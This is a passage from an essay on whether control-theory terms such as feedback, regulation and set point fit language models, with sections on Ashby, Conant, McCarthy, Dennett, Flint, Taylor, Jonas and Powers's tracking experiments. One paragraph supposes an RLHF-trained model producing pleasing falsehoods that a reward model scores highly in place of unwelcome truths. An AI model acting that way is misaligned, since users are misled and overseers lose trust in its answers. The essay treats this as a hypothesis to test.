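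The law gives a necessary condition for regulation, not a sufficient one. A heater with settings of 1, 2, 3 and 4 degrees has as much variety as the one in the table, but the room would still end up at four different temperatures. The law also applies only when no column repeats an outcome. For example, a filter might only be able to pass or block a language model's replies. If the only outcomes that count are "harmful" and "harmless", blocking everything makes every outcome harmless, so one response is enough for any number of prompts. If the replies must also be useful, blocking everything no longer works, and a filter with two responses cannot turn a thousand differently faulty drafts into good answers.

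### What the good regulator theorem proves

Ashby's best-known result among AI researchers comes from *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970). Conant and Ashby considered a system whose states occur with fixed frequencies and a regulator that responds to each state, possibly at random. The state and the response together determine an outcome. They counted a regulator as optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible. Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are, and is zero if the same one always occurs.

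The heater in the table shows how the proof works. Suppose that without heating, the room would be at 15°C on half of all nights and at 10°C on the other half. On the milder nights, the regulator always adds 5 degrees. On the colder nights, it adds either 10 or 15 degrees with equal probability, which brings the room to 20°C or 25°C. The room is then at 20°C on 75% of nights and at 25°C on 25%, with an entropy of about 0.81 bits. If the regulator always added 10 degrees on the colder nights, the room would be at 20°C every night and the entropy would be zero. In general, shifting probability towards a more likely outcome lowers the entropy, so an optimal regulator never mixes responses that lead to different outcomes in the same state.

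An optimal regulator may mix responses that lead to the same outcome. If a gas boiler and an electric heater can each raise the temperature by the required 10 degrees, the regulator can choose between them at random. Always choosing the same one is simpler, and a regulator that does this for every state has exactly one response to each. Conant and Ashby prove that the simplest optimal regulator works this way, so its response is a mathematical function of the system's state. They call it a model because its actions are the system's states "seen through a mapping".

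The slogan is broader than the proof. The regulator that tosses a coin between gas and electricity is as good as any, but its response is not a function of the state. Conant and Ashby admit such cases and call these regulators "unnecessarily complex". *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) likewise points out that the 1970 paper, despite the word "every" in its title, proves the result for only some good regulators.

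The theorem also uses "model" in a very weak sense. If one response happens to suit every state, a regulator that always gives that response counts as a model of the system even though it ignores the system, because a constant response is still a trivial function of the state. "Good" refers only to how constant the regulator keeps the outcome, so one that kept a room at 45°C all year would have a perfect score. The proof also assumes that the regulator's response can depend on the true state. For an animal or an AI agent, working out that state from partial evidence is much of the difficulty and much of the reason to want a model.

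Conant and Ashby nevertheless concluded that a brain, so far as it regulates successfully and efficiently, must learn by forming models of its environment. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) argues that the theorem gives no reason to think machines conscious, but accepts that regulation requires an internal model and says that a thermostat has a model of the room's temperature. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) judges the theorem's premises "highly unlikely to hold in real-world settings" and sees no immediate use for it with neural networks. This second view is safer, because an agent that finishes its tasks reliably may contain a model of the world, but showing that it does requires other evidence, such as an examination of its activations.

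In their 1970 paper, Conant and Ashby thought that correcting errors was a primitive way to regulate, because some error has to occur first. A cow's brain contains a centre that generates heat when its blood cools. But if an experimenter blows ice-cold air past a cow, the temperature in its brain rises without falling first, because nerves in the skin have already sensed the cold. Engineers call regulating in this way feedforward. A steady blood temperature is evidence of regulation but does not show which method produced it, so a strictly functional view supports the word "regulation" more readily than "feedback". Similarly, software that screens prompts before a language model reads them may keep the model's outputs within limits without any output returning to the input.

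### Beliefs for thermostats

People may find it useful to describe regulators as if they contained models, even if regulators need not contain them in any rich sense. In the 2025 version of the theorem, every good regulator has a model, but the model may be trivial, and attributing it to the regulator is a stance that an observer can choose to take. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, John McCarthy (1979) defended a similar view of beliefs. He argued that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand, predict, repair or improve the machine.

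McCarthy's example was a thermostat that switches the heating on when the room is a degree too cold and off when it is a degree too hot. He ascribed three possible beliefs to it, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. The thermostat has no opinions about other subjects, such as the weather, and does not understand the concept of "too cold". McCarthy admitted that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat to understand it, and that he was partly trying to provoke people who thought such talk sloppy. But the same three beliefs apply to thermostats that measure temperature in quite different ways. The functional view is attractive mainly because its descriptions capture what a bimetal strip and a microchip have in common when they do the same job.

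A fault in McCarthy's own heating shows how ascribing beliefs to a thermostat can be useful. The upstairs of his house was too hot, and he asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly "believed" that it was cold there or the furnace thermostat mistakenly "believed" that the water was cold. Neither thermostat was mistaken; a valve had stuck, so the signal to stop the hot water had no effect. Thinking in terms of beliefs gave him a short list of places to look without a wiring diagram.

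To avoid ascribing beliefs to everything, McCarthy preferred the ascription with the fewest beliefs that still accounts for the behaviour. Stones get none, because they neither change nor behave. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who from 1971 developed a similar idea that he called the intentional stance, required that ascribing beliefs improve our predictions. Saying that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the universe and wants to stay there correctly predicts that it will stay put, but anyone could predict that without ascribing the belief. Dennett did count the thermostat as having beliefs, at the bottom of a scale with no sharp break between it and a person.

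The same condition applies to control terms. Suppose a researcher calls an agent's task its set point. The term is useful if it predicts what the agent will do after a diversion nobody has tried before, and predicts it better than a plainer description such as "the model continues the text in front of it". If both descriptions predict the same behaviour, "set point" only makes the account sound more like engineering.

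### Acting once, or trying again

Two AI safety researchers have since tried to say more exactly which behaviour matters. Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* divides what people loosely call optimisation into two clusters. In selection, a process can try any option, score it and discard it, and only the final choice counts. A search algorithm that tests thousands of bridge designs on a computer is doing selection. In control, the system takes a single path through the world. A heat-seeking missile cannot fly ten routes and keep the best, and each turn affects which turns it can make later.

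Selection and control often occur together. A chess program's moves in a real game are control, because it cannot take them back, but it chooses each move by selecting among simulated continuations. Demski was responding to a definition of "optimiser" that covered only systems with an internal search and therefore left out thermostats and plants. He thought this omission was risky because a system could push powerfully towards a bad outcome without searching.

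For a language model, the distinction between selection and control separates activities that the word "optimisation" covers. Training is mostly selection, because the algorithm passes through many settings of the weights and the one that matters is the one the developers keep. Software that generates ten drafts of a reply and sends the highest-scoring one is also performing selection, though it does so while the model is in use. An agent that sends an email or deletes a customer's file is exercising control. When the same agent works on a copy of the files that it can restore at will, its activity is closer to selection. Good results on the copy are therefore weak evidence of how the agent will perform on the real files, where the first serious mistake counts.

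Demski concedes that the line between selection and control is hard to draw, and suggests at one point that they may be two kinds of analysis rather than two kinds of object. They also differ in what an observer can measure. With selection, an observer can compare the result against a list of options. With control, Demski says, one has to imagine what would have happened otherwise, and there is no agreed definition of the system doing nothing.

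In Alex Flint's account, an observer can identify an optimising system by interfering with it, without having to imagine alternatives. Flint defines an optimising system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger region, the basin of attraction, and continues to do so if perturbed on the way. The system includes the thing being changed, so a building site includes the bricks as well as the builders. If someone removes a wall overnight, the builders put it back the next day. Moving billiard balls do not qualify, because displacing one changes where they all come to rest.

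One of Flint's examples is a program that finds the square root of 2 by reducing (x² − 2)² step by step. At each step it subtracts from x a small multiple of the slope, 4x(x² − 2). With a multiple of 0.05 and a start at 1, the estimates are 1.2, 1.334, 1.393, 1.410 and so on, approaching 1.414. If somebody overwrites the estimate with 2 while the program is running, the next value is 1.2 and the sequence continues as before. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if their data were changed like this. The size of the basin still needs checking, even in a program this short. Flint counts every number the variable can hold as part of the basin, but from −1 the program settles at −1.414, and at 0 the slope is zero, so the estimate never moves.

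Flint would count a network that identifies faces in a single pass as an AI system but not as an optimising system, and the same seems true of a language model that gives a one-token answer. An agent together with a software project may well qualify as an optimising system. An experimenter could undo one of the agent's edits, or insert a false statement into its notes, and record whether the project still ends up passing its tests. Flint also asks whether a tiny change can give the system a new target while leaving it as robust as before. A thermostat meets this criterion because somebody can turn the dial. An agent may meet it too, if changing one line of its instructions makes it pursue a different result just as persistently.

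### How much qualifies?

A ball in a valley satisfies Flint's definition, because it rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes and does so again after a push. Flint accepts this and calls it a weak case, because the ball copes with so few kinds of interference. A wall across the slope would stop it, whereas a robot trying to get the ball to the bottom could lift it over. On his account, systems vary in how robustly they optimise, and there is no boundary between those that optimise and those that do not.

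A marble in a bowl still counts as a regulator if regulators must also resist a lasting disturbance. The unheated room failed that requirement because a lasting change outdoors changed its temperature by the same amount. Under a steady sideways breeze, the marble settles a little off centre, and doubling the bowl's curvature roughly halves that offset, much as a higher loop gain shrinks a thermostat's error. An engineer could also put the marble on a flat table, track it with a camera and have a motor push it towards the centre with a force proportional to its distance from the centre. With the same friction, and within the motor's limits, the marble would move as it does in the bowl, so someone who saw only the marble could not tell which arrangement contained a controller.

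Rosenblueth and colleagues could answer that the ball's behaviour is passive, since the energy that returns it to the bottom came from whoever pushed it up the side, while the motor on the table draws on its own supply. This gives the result most people want, but it depends on where the energy comes from, which is a fact about how the system works. The engineer-turned-psychologist William Powers looked for a sensor in his test for a controlled variable, and that also depends on how the system works.

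Dennett's condition excludes the marble more simply, because the term "set point" doesn't help us predict anything about it that we couldn't predict from gravity and the shape of the bowl. But this makes the answer depend on what the observer knows. Someone who couldn't see the bowl would find the term useful. McCarthy remarked that ascribing mental qualities is most useful for systems whose structure we hardly understand, and language models are an extreme case. Almost any description in terms of goals will improve on what we can predict from billions of weights, so language models meet Dennett's condition very easily.

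Suppose an experimenter inserts a rude reply into a chatbot's transcript as if the model had written it, and the model's next replies are polite again. The model may be correcting a deviation, or training may have made polite text the most likely continuation of almost any transcript. The experimenter can delete the rude reply and run the next turn again. If the new replies are the same, the model has a polite default and corrected nothing. If they differ, for instance because an apology is gone, the rude reply affected what came next, as regulation by feedback requires. But this test cuts the path from the model's output back to its input, and a purely behavioural definition was supposed to make it unnecessary to ask about such paths.

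## The case that control terms hide the differences that matter

The early critics of cybernetics would have expected anyone running a behavioural test to end up looking inside the system. They held that words such as "goal" and "purpose" took their meaning from people, and that applying them to a machine brings in assumptions that no experiment on the machine has confirmed.

### Whose goal is it?

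The philosopher Richard Taylor attacked the 1943 paper by Rosenblueth and colleagues in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950). He thought the paper worth examining because the success of Wiener's *Cybernetics* had given it an importance that few had seen at first. He objected, among other things, that nobody can identify the goal of an inanimate object's behaviour without tacitly bringing in human purposes. A torpedo that hits a ship has also burned its fuel, reached a certain depth and destroyed itself. All of these are final conditions, and hitting the ship looks like the goal because we know what navies want.

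An experiment can answer part of this objection. Suppose a lamp next to a thermostat's sensor keeps the sensor close to 20°C while the rest of the room is at 14°C. An experimenter who moves the lamp and opens windows will find that the device holds the sensor's temperature steady and lets the room's temperature vary. The experimenter can identify the controlled variable this way without knowing what anyone wants, but the experiment does not show what the device is for. The occupant's complaint that the thermostat is failing to heat the room depends on what the occupant wants.

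The gap matters more with a language model. Developers who have used RLHF may say that their model aims to be helpful, but its replies may fit equally well with an aim of producing whatever the reward model scores highly. These aims would lead to different replies when a pleasing falsehood would score higher than an unwelcome truth, so an experimenter can test which description fits better. Until someone runs that test, attributing the developers' goal of helpfulness to the model is a guess.

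Taylor also argued that a torpedo which a ship pulls along by a rope on its nose would count as a teleological machine, because it eventually reaches the ship and the rope straightens its course whenever a wave knocks it aside. The 1943 paper excludes this case by reserving purpose for active behaviour, since the towed torpedo gets its energy from the ship. But that does not exclude a torpedo that has its own engine and uses the rope only for steering. Excluding it requires the distinction that a homing torpedo steers by a signal and this one by a pull, which is a fact about the mechanism.

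In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, their reply to Richard Taylor, Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that he objected to almost everything in the original paper, including its definition of behaviour, its use of the word "correlation" and its statement that a system may reach a final condition. They treated some of these objections as merely verbal, with some reason. For instance, he had noticed that their definition of behaviour covered a motionless object with other things moving around it, which a more careful definition would fix. They also thought he relied on too simple an idea of causation, and rebuked him for not saying what he meant by purpose.

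He accepted the rebuke but denied that the omission weakened his criticisms. This seems right, since a definition can be faulty even if its critic offers no alternative. He then supplied his own conception, which relied on beliefs and desires in a broad sense. In this sense, a man whose chair collapses under him had believed that it would hold, even if he had never thought about it. He added that agents don't have to watch their own behaviour to find out what they are trying to do. The philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had already reviewed almost the same thesis as the cyberneticians' in 1917, with the thermostat and the steam-engine governor among his examples. In 1914 Stevenson Smith had described similar behaviour as "auto-adjustment" without connecting it with purpose.

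If we can predict as much about a torpedo with Smith's term, "auto-adjustment", as with "purpose", then "purpose" adds only its associations. But Wiener's side had a motive for keeping "purpose". *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation*, published in 1990, recalls that physicists had rejected final causes and that behaviourist psychologists had then tried to exclude mind, meaning and even animal intelligence from science. A measurable account of purpose promised to bring some of these ideas back into science.

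The reply did not resolve the problem of goals that do not exist. A cat may wait for hours at an empty mousehole. The 1943 definition makes the goal a relation to something else and requires signals from that thing, but there is no mouse to send them. Control theory has part of an answer, because it puts the standard inside the controller. If a heater can bring a room to only 30°C and somebody sets the thermostat to 35°C, the heater runs at full power but the room never reaches the set temperature. Similarly, an agent told to repair a function that isn't in the program may search one file after another, and only the instruction in its context explains its behaviour. This answer keeps the vocabulary but gives up the attempt to define purpose by outward behaviour, because the thermostat's setting and the agent's instruction are both inside the system.

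### Nothing at stake

The philosopher Hans Jonas made a different objection in *A Critique of Cybernetics* (1953). He argued that a servomechanism, a powered device that corrects its position or course by feedback, serves a purpose without having one of its own. The purpose of a homing torpedo, for example, belongs to the people who launch it. Jonas traced the difference between machines and organisms to metabolism. A machine exists whether or not it is running, but an organism has to keep taking in and using matter to exist, so it has something to lose if that activity fails.

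A cleaning robot may be built to return to its charger whenever its battery falls below 20 per cent. If it doesn't reach the charger, it stops, but its owner can charge it a year later and set it to work again, whereas a dog that has starved can't be revived. The robot's loop still has a threshold, a sensor and a corrective action, and an engineer can measure how reliably it works. Jonas could have accepted all of those measurements. His objection doesn't affect the terms "feedback", "set point" or "loop gain", because their definitions don't cover what the outcome means to the system.

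The argument does count against inferences that control terms invite. A reader who learns that an agent "maintains" its goal or "defends" a set point may conclude that the agent needs the goal, or would mind losing it. "Homeostasis" is harder to justify because its definition implies harm, since it refers to limits that an organism must stay within to live. When an agent drifts from its task, the user gets a bad result, but nobody has shown that the agent is worse off. A writer who means the word literally therefore has to say what the harm to the AI system is, and "regulation" is the better word if nobody can.

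Jonas's boundary is less sharp than the robot and the dog suggest. Clinics freeze human embryos, which nearly stops their metabolism, and thaw them years later. An engineer could also build a cleaning robot that melts its own circuits when the battery runs out. That robot would perish if its regulation failed, but it seems wrong to say that this gives it a purpose of its own. So irreversible loss is not enough to give a machine something at stake in Jonas's sense. Whether the machine would also have to feel something is a separate question.

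### Names that run ahead of results

A name can mislead the people who build a system as well as those who read about it. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), Drew McDermott complained that AI researchers used "wishful mnemonics", naming parts of their programs after what they hoped the parts would do. If a programmer calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND, people, including the programmer, start to credit it with understanding. McDermott suggested calling the loop G0034 instead and seeing whether the programmer could still convince anyone that it understood something. He thought the General Problem Solver, a famous early program, would have caused less needless excitement if it had been called the "Local Feature-Guided Network Searcher".

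People now risk making the same mistake with "self-correction". In writing about language models, the term often means that a model is given its own answer and asked to find errors and revise. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 sums right at first. On the second attempt it corrects 8 wrong answers and changes 11 right ones to wrong, which leaves 67 right. People may still call the procedure self-correction because the name describes what they wanted it to do. If they followed McDermott, they would call it a second pass and report both the 8 answers it corrected and the 11 it spoiled.

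The "self" in "self-regulation" can also mislead. Suppose the software around an agent puts the task description back into its context every ten steps. This may well keep the agent on course, but a programmer chose the interval and a user supplied the task. Whether "self" is justified depends on where one draws the boundary of the system, as with the heated room, and the word hides that choice. Gubernaut, the add-on controller for language models, tracks a number called "arousal", and that name could mislead in a similar way. If the number were called x, few readers would find its decline after an apology remarkable.

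Control terms have an advantage over UNDERSTAND. AI researchers in 1976 had no agreed test of understanding, but regulation can be tested by applying a lasting disturbance. McDermott's warning therefore applies most strongly to writers who use a control term without running this test.

### What borrowed words bring with them

In 2024 the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the neuroscientist Anna Christina Nobre described the problem as one that affects whole vocabularies. In their account, a new science develops faster than its language, so it borrows terms from neighbouring fields, and those terms keep some of their old associations. Floridi and Nobre adapted this idea from the German jurist Carl Schmitt, who argued in 1922 that modern concepts of the state are secularised theological concepts, and that the omnipotent God had become the omnipotent lawgiver.

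AI researchers borrowed "learning", "memory" and "attention" from the sciences of mind and brain. In those sciences, attention means giving priority to the signals that matter for what a person or animal is doing. In a language model, it is a calculation of numerical weights for the words in the context. Floridi and Nobre regard the similarity as superficial. Psychologists and neuroscientists also took "encoding", "filtering" and "information processing" from computing and information theory. Because minds and machines are now described in the same words, a researcher who compares them may find similarities that exist only in the vocabulary.

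Floridi and Nobre are much less critical of control terms. They list "feedback loop", "control theory" and "adaptive system" among the terms AI took from cybernetics, and suggest that AI may be the rightful heir to that vocabulary. They object instead to words from psychology and biology. By that standard, "homeostasis" is suspect because Cannon coined it for living bodies, but "feedback" is acceptable. The two categories overlap, however, since "adaptation" is among their examples of biological and psychological borrowing, while "adaptive system" is on the cybernetic list. The cyberneticians built their vocabulary to cover both animals and machines, so a word that reached AI through cybernetics may still have biological associations.

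Floridi and Nobre expect the meanings of scientific terms to adjust as knowledge grows, and they don't think anyone can reform the language of a science by decree. People still speak of sunrise, for example, without believing that the sun goes round the Earth. Their other example is horsepower. To sell steam engines, James Watt measured the work of horses and defined one horsepower as lifting 33,000 pounds by one foot in a minute, and people now use the unit without taking its name literally.

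The example of horsepower is encouraging, but Watt defined the term by a measurement, so two engineers who disagreed about an engine's horsepower could test it and find out who was right. "Loop gain" has a similar definition. "Homeostasis" has no agreed measure when applied to AI agents, so two researchers could watch the same agent and still disagree about whether it was homeostatic. Learning more about agents won't settle the term's meaning unless researchers also agree on what to measure.

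A precise definition doesn't always prevent misunderstanding. Baria and Cross (2021), in *The brain is a computer is a brain*, discuss the argument that brains and laptops are both literally computers because both satisfy an abstract mathematical definition. They allow that this may be true, but point out that a gun is also literally a hole-puncher, if a hole-puncher is anything that makes holes. It would be irresponsible for an institution to campaign on that statement, even though it is accurate. Similarly, a company that calls its chatbot "self-regulating" may have a defensible definition in mind, but its customers, or legislators deciding whether to require inspections, may take the phrase to mean that nobody else needs to watch the chatbot.

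It is unclear how much harm such wording does. Baria and Cross cite experiments in which single phrases changed people's attitudes, for example by calling crime a "virus" or a "beast". But researchers in the Netherlands followed up the crime experiment in 2014 and found no effect of the metaphor. The other experiments concerned subjects such as climate change and genetically altered food, so they are weak evidence about "feedback" or "set point".

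Baria and Cross also describe a dispute at Stanford Medical Center, where administrators got access to COVID-19 vaccines before front-line staff and blamed an "algorithm". It was a fairly simple formula that a few people had designed, but protesters in the lobby cursed the algorithm. Baria and Cross ask whether a plainer word, such as "formula", would have directed the anger at the administrators. Nobody can know, but the case shows how a technical term can replace the name of whoever made a decision. The phrase "the system's set point" can do the same, because it doesn't mention who chose the value.

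Steen, Timan and colleagues (2024), in *We need better images of AI and better conversations about AI*, think that cybernetic language can make the decision-makers visible again. They object to pictures of AI as a shiny humanoid robot or a floating blue brain, which suggest that it works independently of people. They prefer diagrams of feedback loops. In their example, two soldiers send five robots, such as four-legged, dog-like ones, to search buildings that an enemy has attacked. A robot uses its sensors to climb the stairs, and the soldiers use its camera images to choose where it goes next. A wider diagram adds loops through the commanders, who are responsible for the larger decisions, and through stored records that help later missions. Further loops connect to the company that wrote the software and to liability law.

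This is a thought experiment, so it is not evidence that people reason better with such diagrams. The benefit also depends on what the diagram includes. A diagram of only the robot, its sensors and the stairs would be just as correct but would again leave out the people. Steen and colleagues add that feedback must reach the right people at the right moment and in a form they can act on, which an arrow on a diagram doesn't guarantee.

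Even Baria and Cross, who want a new lexicon for AI, find control language useful for exposing a harm. They describe a police force that trains a prediction tool on past arrests, sends officers to the neighbourhoods the tool picks out, and adds the new arrests to its data. The same neighbourhoods, mostly Black and Brown ones, then become even more likely targets. The word "loop" draws attention to the police's part in producing the data that seem to confirm the tool, which the word "prediction" conceals. But when Baria and Cross call AI a "social control system", they use "control" in a sense closer to the political one of power over people. The loop they describe also widens a difference between neighbourhoods instead of holding anything steady.

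### A thermostat beside a language model

The table lists the main ways critics say a language model differs from a thermostat in a heated room, with a reply to each.

| Respect | Thermostat and room | Language model or agent | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set point | Somebody chooses a number | Training produces tendencies that nobody chose one by one | The body holds its temperature at a value nobody chose, and an agent's user does choose its task |
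| Error | A number, found by subtraction | Often text, which a person or program has to interpret | Some errors are numbers, such as a count of failed software tests |
| Plant | Well-understood physics | No good equations for how behaviour responds to inputs | Simple controllers can work with very rough models |
| Surroundings | Passive: the weather does not plan around the thermostat | Users and attackers can anticipate a safeguard | An agent that only runs code on a closed computer has mostly passive surroundings |
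| Who chooses the standard | Usually the occupant | Developers, human raters, businesses and users, who may disagree | Occupants also disagree about the temperature |

The first difference is the weakest part of the case. If a learned set point disqualified a system from being a regulator, an evolved one would presumably disqualify the body too, and the term "homeostasis" would no longer apply in physiology. The second difference makes measurement harder, to a degree that depends on the task.

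The third applies even to household thermostats. People install them without any equations for their houses, but they know that the heater makes the room warmer. If an installer connected an air conditioner by mistake, the thermostat would turn on the cooling when the room was cold. Negative feedback would become positive, and the room would get colder until the machine reached its limit. With a language model, even the direction of an effect can be uncertain, which is a worse problem for control than uncertainty about its size. An instruction not to mention a subject puts that subject into the text the model reads, and may sometimes make a mention more likely.

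The last row is more about people than mechanisms. Two people who share a room can see the thermostat dial and argue about it, but a chatbot's user usually can't see which raters' judgements shaped its answers or what instructions a business has added. The term "set point" therefore suggests a single visible choice where there may have been hundreds of hidden ones.

No general list of differences can decide between the three views, because a given difference may matter for one system and not for another. The views part on three questions of fact, and the answers may vary between a model in training, a finished model in conversation and an agent at work:

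1. What is fed back? Somebody has to trace which output, or which of its effects, returns to the system, and show that it changes what the system does next.
2. Is anything regulated? There has to be a variable that stays near some value, or within limits, when outside influences would otherwise move it.
3. Do control theory's measures and guarantees carry over? A loop gain would have to be measurable and to predict new cases, and a proof of stability would have to rest on assumptions that hold for the actual system.

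The functional view requires only that the answer to the second question be yes, since a regulator may work by feedforward. The strong form of the literal view, which is meant to provide engineering guarantees, also requires a yes to the third. The critics claim that control terms lead people to assume the answer to all three is yes before anybody has checked.

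## What psychology learned from adopting control theory

Psychologists began describing people as control systems decades before anyone described a language model that way, so their experience bears on all three questions. In 1960 George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram proposed that the feedback loop should replace the reflex as the basic unit of behaviour. A person hammering a nail, for example, checks whether the head is flush with the wood, strikes it if it isn't, and checks again. Other psychologists later used feedback loops to explain motivation at work, the effects of stress, and how people manage the impression they make. A few used control theory's equations and tests, but many kept only the idea of a loop that closes the gap between a goal and the present state.

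### Four blunders

Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, took the borrowing most literally. He complained that a cybernetic revolution in psychology had seemed about to start in the 1940s and was still about to start thirty years later. He blamed four blunders in how psychologists and engineers had applied control theory, rather than the theory itself.

Some psychologists dismissed control theory as a machine analogy. In 1960 the president of the Society of Engineering Psychologists said that whenever anyone used the word "model", he replaced it with "analogy". Powers answered that the machines had been modelled on people and animals. Engineers designed servomechanisms to take over jobs that only people and animals had been able to do, such as holding a meter reading steady, and in the 1930s they had to study how a human controller did the job before they could imitate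 it. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the comparison arbitrary, but it can't show that people contain the machine's parts. Pocket calculators also took over work from people, and they don't do arithmetic the way a clerk does.

Another mistake was to describe control from an onlooker's point of view. The owner of a heating system cares about the temperature of the room, but the thermostat holds steady only the temperature at its sensor, so a lamp placed beside it can leave the room cold. Powers concluded that control systems control what they sense, not what they do. A driver on a gusty road keeps the car in the middle of the lane, as she sees it, by constantly moving the steering wheel. Someone who recorded only the wheel would find its movements erratic, because they offset the wind. Powers reversed the behaviourist B. F. Skinner's claim that behaviour is controlled by its consequences,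 arguing that animals behave in order to control the consequences that affect them.

Powers traced a blunder in psychology to a diagram in Wiener's *Cybernetics*. In the diagram, an arrow marked "input" enters a subtractor, which compares it with the feedback signal. The arrow is the set point, which engineers draw as coming from outside because a person outside the machine turns the dial. Psychologists naturally took it to mean a stimulus, something the organism sees or hears. But what the system senses arrives by the feedback path, and the diagram leaves out disturbances. Reading the arrow as a stimulus produces a model of a person who reacts to events, which is the theory of behaviour that the diagram could have replaced. According to Powers, processes inside an organism fix its set points, nobody outside can reach them directly, and "purpose" is another name for them. A language model's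 prompt can cause the same confusion, since one piece of text can both give an agent its task and report what has just happened.

The remaining blunder came from research on pilots and gunners. In a typical experiment, the subject used a lever to keep a moving cursor on a mark, and the experimenter labelled the distance between them "error" in a diagram. That distance is an error only by the experimenter's standard. A helmsman may deliberately hold the compass a few degrees off the intended course to allow for the difference between magnetic and true north. Laboratory subjects aim for zero because the experimenter told them to, and if one aims elsewhere, the experimenter can only stop and explain the task again. Powers objected that this analysis treats the subject as a box that responds to errors and overlooks the subject's ability to choose what counts as an error.

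### The cursor and the handle

Powers tested these ideas in six tracking experiments. A practised subject sat at a screen and held a handle that tilted up and down. Sixty times a second, a computer added the handle's position to a slowly varying random number and set the height of a cursor to the sum. If the random number pushed the cursor up by 30 millimetres, the subject could bring it back only by moving the handle the equivalent of 30 millimetres down. The subject could see the cursor but could not sense the random number, which served as the disturbance. A typical run lasted a minute. Powers used a different disturbance pattern for every run because a critic had suggested that subjects were memorising the smooth waves he used at first.

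When Powers asked subjects to keep the cursor level with the centre of the screen, it typically strayed by about 2 per cent of full scale, and the handle's movements were nearly a mirror image of the disturbance. He estimated a loop gain of at least 30, against 9 for the heated room, so about one thirty-first of each disturbance went uncorrected. When he asked subjects to choose some other height, they held the cursor there just as well. The apparatus hadn't changed, so the set point must have come from the subject. Subjects could also keep the cursor moving in a slow, regular rhythm of their own, while the handle, the only thing they actually moved, wandered irregularly.

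In these experiments, the handle's position typically correlated with the disturbance at above 0.99 in absolute value, although the subject couldn't sense the disturbance. The cursor was the subject's only source of information, yet its position usually correlated with the handle's at less than 0.1. A researcher using the usual statistical methods to find the cause of the handle movements would pick the disturbance and discard the cursor. The feedback loop explains both figures. When control is good, the handle movements nearly cancel the disturbance, so the cursor moves too little to correlate strongly with anything.

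Powers demonstrated a related trap, which he called the behavioural illusion, by changing how the handle affected the cursor. Near the centre of the screen, a small movement of the handle had a third of the effect it had at the edges. Subjects controlled the cursor as accurately as before, and most noticed nothing, although they had to move the handle three times as far to correct a small disturbance near the centre as an equal one near the edge. A graph of handle position against disturbance therefore showed a smooth curve, which Powers had programmed into the computer but a psychologist might have taken for a law of the human nervous system. In a more extreme version, he reversed the handle's effect near the centre, which turned negative feedback into positive. A few subjects complained that the handle was broken, but they jumped across the reversed region to the next place where they could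 hold the cursor steady.

Powers thought the same illusion affected research on animals. In a fixed-ratio experiment, a rat gets one food pellet for every n presses of a lever. Suppose the rat keeps its intake at 2 pellets a minute. It will press 20 times a minute if each pellet requires 10 presses, and 40 times if each requires 20. If the experimenter also drops in 1 free pellet a minute, the rat on the 10-press schedule will press only 10 times a minute, and with 2 free pellets it will stop. Powers said these predictions matched published observations, though he noted that they would fail on very demanding schedules. An experimenter can predict all these pressing rates from one measurement of the rat's preferred intake, and so learns little else about the rat from them.

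Powers also warned against treating behaviour as a chain in which each stimulus produces a response, which produces the next stimulus. He insisted on doing the arithmetic because this account sounds reasonable in words. If a subject with a gain of 30 made the full response at every step, each error would produce another 30 times as large in the opposite direction. The loop settles only if each step covers a small part of the distance to the full response. By his equations, the ideal fraction is 1/31, and at 2/31 the swings never die out.

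### Finding out what someone controls

In his fifth experiment, Powers put four cursors side by side on the screen, each with its own random disturbance. The handle moved all four at once, the first and third in one direction and the second and fourth in the other. The subject picked one cursor and held it steady. To find out which, an experimenter can use what Powers called the test for the controlled quantity:

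1. Guess which variable the person is controlling, for example the height of the second cursor.
2. Disturb that variable, or record the disturbances already acting on it.
3. Calculate how much it would move if the person's actions had no connection with the disturbance.
4. Measure how much it does move. If it moves far less than predicted because the person's actions cancel the disturbance, the guess is probably right. If it moves about as much as predicted, try another variable.
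5. Stop the person from sensing the variable. If the person was controlling it, control should now fail.

Suppose the disturbance and the handle each typically move the second cursor by 30 millimetres. If they were unrelated, their effects would sometimes add and sometimes cancel, and the cursor would typically move by the square root of 30² + 30², or about 42 millimetres. If it moves by only 2, the handle must be cancelling the disturbance. A neighbouring cursor, which gets the same handle movements but a different disturbance, will move by about 42. Powers turned this comparison into a stability score, which is zero for an uncontrolled variable and negative for one that behaviour stabilises. Controlled cursors typically scored between −4 and −9. The others scored between −1 and +1 on short runs and close to zero over ten minutes. When Powers covered the controlled cursor with a strip of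 cardboard, the subject lost control of it, while covering the other three made no difference.

The cardboard strip matters because it distinguishes a person from a marble in a bowl. The marble would pass the first four steps because it resists a steady breeze, but it has no sensor to cover.

The sixth experiment shows how a tester can go wrong. Powers asked subjects to hold constant some feature of the display other than the position of a cursor. Many were baffled until he gave hints, but then managed it, for example by keeping the first and fourth cursors level with each other while both wandered up and down. Someone who tested the height of either cursor would conclude that the subject was controlling nothing, even though the subject was tightly controlling the difference between the two heights. Powers counted 16 features that a subject could control with the one handle, though only one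 at a time. A failed test is therefore evidence against one guess about what is being controlled, not against control in general, and this also applies when researchers test language models.

These experiments are convincing evidence about tracking. Powers described them in general terms, reported typical results from practised subjects and judged the rhythmic patterns by eye, but the effects are too large to depend on fine statistics. His conclusions went well beyond tracking. He expected control theory to revolutionize psychology and biology, and to apply to social systems. The relevant variable on the screen is visible, changes continuously and responds at once to the handle. A person trying to be a good parent has no such variable to work with, and nobody has measured a loop gain for that goal. Reviewing the claims of Richard Marken, who took up Powers's approach, The Psychologist asked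 whether it could provide a revolution or was a "radical, but ultimately hollow, idea" with a cult-like following. It did agree that psychologists constantly use the word "control", as in "attentional control" and "locus of control", while doing little work on how control happens.

### Goals as set points

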